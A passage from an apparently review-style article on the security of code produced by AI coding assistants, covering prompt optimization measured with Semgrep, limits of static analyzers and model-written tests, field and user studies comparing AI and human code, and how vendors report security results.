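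Einstein and colleagues compared the optimized prompts with two hand-written prompts on 250 new requests. One hand-written prompt asked for secure production code, and the other also described the weakness being tested. Even with the second, Semgrep flagged 23% of programs on average, and 12.7% of programs passed their tests but were flagged. The optimized prompts reduced the share of flagged programs by up to 48%, while the share that passed the tests stayed about the same or, for some models, rose. On 203 requests adapted from real sessions with coding agents, the share of programs that passed the tests without being flagged rose by up to 13.5% with the optimized prompts.

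This is a better result for working code than most security prompts achieve, but the study used Semgrep to choose the requests, guide the optimizer and score the outcome. On the SecEvalPlus benchmark, Semgrep and Bandit together had flagged only about one in twenty vulnerable programs, so a prompt that nearly halves the alerts may leave most vulnerabilities in place. The functional tests are also lenient, because a language model wrote them and the coding model could read them first. Nobody appears to have tested the optimized prompts against real exploits. Einstein and colleagues estimate the cost at about $150 per model, but the figures they cite, 50 million tokens at $15 per million, come to $750. Either amount is small for a company that uses the prompt on every request.

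### Code in public projects and what vendors report

Studies of public code give some indication of how many flaws survive a developer's review, which benchmarks can't measure. In a field study that Kadam summarizes, Yujia Fu and colleagues examined code from Copilot and two other assistants in GitHub projects and found 43 classes of weaknesses. Another team traced analyzer alerts to AI-written commits in thousands of repositories. Most of the alerts concerned style and structure rather than security, but many of the problems remained in the latest versions of the projects. Neither study shows that the developers would have written safer code on their own.

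Comparisons with human programmers have given mixed results. In a user study by Perry and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe it was secure. Asare and colleagues tested Copilot on C and C++ code where human developers had introduced vulnerabilities. Copilot repeated the flaw more often than it produced the fix, but less often than the humans had. This comparison favours Copilot by design, because the humans had failed in every case. Perry's study is the better guide to how an assistant affects a person's work, although it predates current agents.

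Vendors could answer some of these questions, since they can see what their models suggest and what users keep. GitHub added a filter for insecure suggestions to Copilot in 2023 but released it without an evaluation of how many flaws it stopped or how much useful code it blocked. Santos de Moura and colleagues observe that vendors still present new models mainly through functional scores. They recommend also publishing the secure-and-correct rate and comparing each model with its predecessor class by class. An average can hide declines in individual classes. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than the older GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 classes where models did worst.
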